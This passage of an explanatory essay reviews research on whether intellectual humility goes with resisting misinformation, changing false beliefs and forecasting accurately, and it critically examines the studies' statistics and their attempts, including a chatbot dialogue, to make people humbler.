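| To get vaccinated | .11 | −.04 to .27 |
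| Not to share fake news | .06 | −.08 to .20 |
| **Behaviour** | .30 | .03 to .57 |
| COVID precautions | .34 | .09 to .59 |

Suppose that half of 200 people believe a false claim, and that the correlation between humility and belief is −.15. About 42 or 43 of the humbler 100 would believe it, compared with 57 or 58 of the other 100. That difference could matter across a whole country, but it would be a poor basis for guessing whether a particular person believes the claim.

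The average is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −.19 to −.12, but individual results vary much more. The likely range for beliefs includes zero, so in some settings humbler people may believe slightly more misinformation. Bowes and Fazio also found signs of publication bias in the research on conspiracy theories, and correcting for it changed the correlation from −.11 to −.21. A stronger correlation after correction is odd, because journals that prefer striking results should make the published average too strong. Such corrections can be unstable when results vary this much, so the uncorrected figure seems safer.

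The correlation of .30 for behaviour is weak evidence that humility affects what people do more than what they believe, because 47 of the 60 correlations behind it concerned self-reported COVID precautions, such as handwashing and keeping a distance from others. The correlation was .14 for looking up information against one's own view and .05 for general health habits, and neither differed reliably from zero. People can wash their hands because they are anxious, because their employer insists or because an elderly parent lives with them, so we can infer little from the larger correlation about how well they reason. People who like to seem responsible may also report both more humility and more precautions.

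### Why broad scales show stronger links

The link with misinformation was generally stronger for the Comprehensive scale than for the General scale, which is mostly about accepting that one may be wrong. It also varied among the four parts of the Comprehensive scale. Lack of overconfidence was always associated with less misinformation, with correlations of .21 to .28 in size across the various kinds of belief and sharing fake news. The correlations were .17 to .19 for not feeling threatened by disagreement and only .04 to .08 for respecting other people's views.

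Bowes and Fazio conclude that a combination of self-knowledge, feelings and behaviour towards others predicts resistance to misinformation better than any of these alone. This is plausible, because a man may accept in principle that he could be wrong but still feel insulted when his sister questions his theory about the moon landings. However, respecting other people's views does not protect against misinformation when those views are wrong.

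Another possible explanation is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with any statement. Yes-sayers will agree that the government is hiding aliens, so they look gullible. They also look arrogant on the two parts with the strongest links, where every statement is reversed so that agreeing lowers the humility score. This strengthens the link. On the General scale, the same people look humble, which weakens it. The true correlation may lie between the two. Researchers could test this by reversing half the statements in both the humility and misinformation questionnaires.

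The participants were mostly Americans who took part online, and many of them probably believed little misinformation to begin with. If hardly anyone in a study believes a claim, humility can't make much difference to who believes it. The correlations may therefore understate the link among people more at risk of believing misinformation, or may not apply to them at all.

### Whether humble people merely doubt everything

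A person who disbelieved every headline would get a perfect score on a questionnaire that listed only false ones. Humble people are supposed to be aware of their limits, which might make them doubt true headlines as well as false ones. Their lower belief in misinformation would then reflect general caution rather than good judgement.

Suppose Petra and Quentin each read 30 true headlines and 30 false ones. The table shows their scores on the measures used for overclaiming, where *d*′ is the ability to tell true headlines from false ones and a positive bias means caution.

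| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | *d*′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Quentin | 9 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Quentin rejects most true headlines and is much worse than Petra at telling true headlines from false ones. But he believes half as many false headlines as she does, so he would look like the better judge in a study that counted only those.

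*Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight* (Prike, Holloway and Ecker, 2024) tested whether humble people are more like Petra or Quentin. The 246 participants completed three humility questionnaires. They also judged whether each of 60 headlines was true, as half of them were, and decided whether to report or withhold each judgement. From these responses, the researchers could measure how well people told true headlines from false ones, how well they told their own right judgements from their wrong ones, and how inclined they were in general to call headlines false or to withhold answers.

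Humbler people were better at making both distinctions, and humility was unrelated to the general inclinations. These results are good evidence against the objection. They also agree with *Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability*, where humbler people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely without being lower overall.

In Prike and colleagues' study, withholding a judgement was much like saying "I don't know". Humbler people were better at choosing when to do it, but showed no general tendency to do it more. Whitcomb and colleagues had predicted that humble people would say "I don't know" much more often. The study doesn't refute this prediction, because 246 people are too few to rule out a small tendency, and because giving a wrong answer to a computer isn't embarrassing, so people who bluff in company might withhold answers freely in an online experiment.

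The flossing experiment also counts against the objection. Among people who seldom flossed, the humbler ones rated the strong essay higher than the less humble ones did. If they had doubted everything, they would have rated it lower.

Humble people also seem to be selective about what they check. PsyPost's *People with greater intellectual humility show greater scrutiny toward fake news* (2021) describes research in which humbler people were more willing to investigate false headlines about COVID, but not real ones. The researchers had not tested whether investigating helped, and they acknowledged that it might backfire by making people too sure of a false claim. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues later found, in *Fallibility Salience Increases Intellectual Humility* (2023), that investigating did help people tell true political claims from false ones.

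### Changing a mistaken belief

Avoiding a false belief is different from giving one up. Humble people seem to approve of changing one's mind. Leary and colleagues had 205 Americans read about a politician who had reversed his position on an environmental issue and said that he had learned more about it. Humbler participants were more willing to vote for him, but only among Republicans. The study also didn't test whether humbler people change their own minds, which is harder than forgiving a politician for changing his.

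Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, studied people who held a false belief. In the first study, 495 Americans who thought that childhood vaccines could be unsafe filled in three humility questionnaires and rated their beliefs about vaccines from 0 to 100. They then saw links to five short, accurate passages about the benefits of vaccines. They could open any number of the links, or none, before rating their beliefs again. The second study had 389 participants, who believed that the 2020 presidential election had been rigged for Joe Biden. The researchers contacted them again two months later.

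In both studies, humbler people looked at more of the opposing information, and people who looked at more of it moved further from their false belief. But humility did not predict how far people moved. Small sample size alone doesn't explain this, because the first study had about a 95% chance of detecting an extra shift of 1.7 points on the 100-point scale for each point of humility on a seven-point scale.

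The three findings can all be true, because an indirect effect through two weak relationships is weaker than either one. Suppose humility correlated at .20 with reading the information, and reading correlated at .30 with changing one's mind. If reading were the only route, humility would correlate at .20 × .30 = .06 with changing one's mind, which would be very hard to detect.

Gollwitzer and colleagues let participants choose whether to read the passages, so those who did may already have been wavering. The vaccine study also admitted anyone who chose the middle of the scale or higher, so some participants probably had no settled belief to give up. The predicted chain was not statistically significant in the first 179 people, so the researchers recruited another 316. They disclosed this and adjusted for the greater risk of a false positive, but the extra recruitment is still a reason to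 want a replication.

Bowes and Fazio also point out that among people already committed to such beliefs, humility went with slightly more conspiracy belief, whereas it usually goes with less. Perhaps some people who pride themselves on questioning everything also question the official account of the election. The narrow range of beliefs among participants could also have distorted the correlation.

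If humility is a mean between arrogance and diffidence, the humblest people might be those who hold their beliefs with moderate strength, with less humility at both extremes. *Intellectual Humility and Belief Extremity* tests this with several humility measures in data from more than 4,000 people. The pattern appeared for political beliefs, but there was little evidence of it for irreligious beliefs, and the results for religious beliefs went against it.

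These mixed results are less of a problem for humility than they may seem, because a strong belief is a mistake only if the evidence for it is weak. Most people, for example, are rightly certain that Paris is in France. On Hazlett's account, a person can also keep a firm religious conviction while admitting that she doesn't know whether it is knowledge. Researchers need questions with known answers to learn whether humble people hold their beliefs as strongly as they should.

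### Forecasting and open-minded thinking

Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. From 2011 to 2013, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on a given date. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 questions. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The average forecaster scored 0.30, while someone who gave every possible outcome the same chance would have scored 0.53.

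The forecasters took a seven-statement test of actively open-minded thinking beforehand. The table compares that test with other predictors, with the signs reversed so that a positive correlation means greater accuracy.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | .49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | .30 |
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Pattern puzzles | .23 |
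| Political knowledge (two tests) | .18 and .20 |
| Training in probability | .17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |

More open-minded forecasters were slightly more accurate. The link was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, although a small link did appear in a fuller statistical model. The test of open-mindedness may have been too imprecise to show a stronger link. Its reliability was only .65, and correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to about .13. The forecasters were also unusually open-minded, averaging 5.9 out of 7, which left less room for differences between them.

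How often people revised their forecasts was much more strongly linked to accuracy, and willingness to revise seems like a form of humility. Part of the frequent revisers' advantage came from being able to use later news. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the advantage disappeared. People who endorsed changing their minds in response to evidence also revised hardly more often than others did (the correlation between open-minded thinking and revision frequency was only .05).

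Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed research on what identifies good forecasters and sorted the predictors into five groups, roughly in order of strength. Tests of thinking style, personality and intelligence came fourth, behind past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, and behaviour such as revising forecasts, and ahead only of expertise. An organisation that wants good forecasters would therefore do better to track people's accuracy than to give applicants a questionnaire.

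Other research also favours actively open-minded thinking. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* reports that people who score high on it are less prone to paranormal beliefs, paranoia and support for political violence. These are correlations, despite the word "protects" in the title, and paranoia could well make a person less open-minded.

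All of this is only indirect evidence about humility. Definitions of actively open-minded thinking include recognising that one's judgement is fallible, but the test measures people's beliefs about how evidence should be treated, not whether they notice and admit their own limitations. The chairman of debates who never doubts his memory could do well on it. According to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, the better forecasters also had a competitive streak, which doesn't fit well with the view that humble people care little about status.

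Nor can one infer a link by joining two correlations. Suppose humility correlated at .50 with open-minded thinking, which correlates at .10 with accuracy. If *a* and *b* are those two correlations, the correlation between humility and accuracy could be anything within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)),

which here runs from −.81 to .91. If open-minded thinking were the only connection between them, it would be .05.

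Forecasters also have to treat beliefs as probabilities, saying 70% rather than just "yes". *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* describes two studies in which people who were humbler in general were no more likely to hold their beliefs this way. But people were humbler about the specific political and moral beliefs that they did hold as probabilities. A direct test would be to give forecasters a humility questionnaire before a tournament and check whether their results predicted their Brier scores after controlling for intelligence and knowledge.

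### Which causes which

Even where humility and good reasoning are correlated, humility may not be the cause. Bowes and Fazio describe Justin, a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory who went to Washington for the rally of January 6, 2021. He left as the mob reached the Capitol steps, and later described wondering, "did I just get duped?" Someone who realizes he was fooled may become humbler because he has started to reason better. Forecasting might also make people humbler. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, reports that participants in a two-year tournament about American politics held more moderate political views than nonparticipants, though moderate people may have been more eager to take part.

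The best way to find out is to make some people humbler and see whether their reasoning improves. Koetke and colleagues approached the question in steps, with three preregistered studies of 889 people in total. In the first study, investigating political claims made people better at telling true from false. In the second, humbler people investigated more. In the third, reminding people that they can be wrong increased their humility.

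Together, these studies suggest that reminders of fallibility could protect people from misinformation, but each study supports a different link between the reminder and accuracy. If each link is weak, a reminder could have a tiny effect on accuracy, as in the example of people reading about vaccines. The researchers controlled for education, open-mindedness and political orientation, according to PsyPost's *Intellectually humble individuals are more likely to investigate political misinformation* (2022). Koetke told the site that all the studies took place in a controlled setting and that researchers should try to repeat them in the real world, where people don't get such reminders before they go online.

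### A quiz and a conversation

Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues (2025), in *Can reasoning make you humble?*, tried to make people humbler by giving them a knowledge test, on the theory that answering hard questions makes people notice how little they know. In the first study, 260 volunteers filled in the General scale before and after the test, all within five minutes. Their average rose from 4.10 to 4.18 on a five-point scale, or about 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, 828 Italians filled in the scale, then returned two weeks later to take the test and fill in the scale again. The test covered topics including climate change, a classic Italian novel and a virus that affects cats. Their average rose from 71.1 to 72.2 out of 100, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

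Neither study had a control group, so the rise may have come from answering the same questionnaire twice. The researchers measured humility only right after the test and did not check whether anyone reasoned better. They also concede that the rise in the first study could have occurred because people guessed what the experiment was about.

Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, used a stronger design, randomly assigning 400 Americans to one of two chatbot conversations that each lasted about 12 minutes. In one, the chatbot explained intellectual humility, had people apply it to various situations, and asked them for examples of their own. It kept asking Socratic questions about whatever they said. In the other, people discussed firefighters, the health system, or whether cats are better than dogs.

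People in the humility conversation gained 0.26 points on the seven-point General scale, and the others gained 0.07. The 0.19-point difference was the same two weeks later, when 346 people answered again. Mahjabin and Baten report an effect of 0.46 standard deviations immediately and 0.41 after two weeks, which they call moderate. But they divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, which was small because most people changed little. Dividing by the standard deviation of the humility scores themselves, 0.76 points, gives an effect of about 0.25.

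Most participants didn't change noticeably. The researchers calculated that a gain had to be at least about 0.78 points for them to be confident it was more than measurement error. In the humility conversation, 14.5% of people gained that much, compared with 4.5% in the other conversation.

The control group's results also cast doubt on the knowledge test. After a chat about pets or firefighters, people's humility scores rose by about 0.10 standard deviations, roughly as much as after the quizzes. These chats are unlikely to have made people humbler, so scores probably drift upwards when people answer the same six statements again.

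Even with a control group, some weaknesses of self-report matter a great deal when the treatment teaches people the right answers, though they matter little when researchers compare strangers. The chatbot taught people that humility means knowing one's limits, being open to opposing views and revising one's beliefs. They then answered questions on the General scale about whether they question their opinions, value different ones and change their minds when they meet new evidence. After 12 minutes of learning why these are good things, they had an obvious reason to agree, and they could easily remember the lesson for two weeks.

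Mahjabin and Baten did not measure reasoning, and they accept that their results don't establish any effect on it. They argue that behaviour is hard to interpret, since someone may be polite in a disagreement because she is humble or because she hates conflict. Telling true headlines from false ones is not ambiguous in this way, so the same experiment could end by asking participants to judge Prike and colleagues' 60 headlines, with the option to withhold an answer. If the humility conversation made people better at choosing which judgements to withhold, the result would be hard to explain by a wish to sound humble.

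There is better evidence for teaching people to reason than for teaching them to be humble. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module that took less than an hour, using four years of forecasting tournaments. Forecasters who had the training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't. An earlier version of the training taught people to look for comparable past events and average several estimates, and warned them about wishful thinking and clinging to old beliefs. The warnings have something in common with humility, but the experiments don't show whether they helped improve the forecasts.
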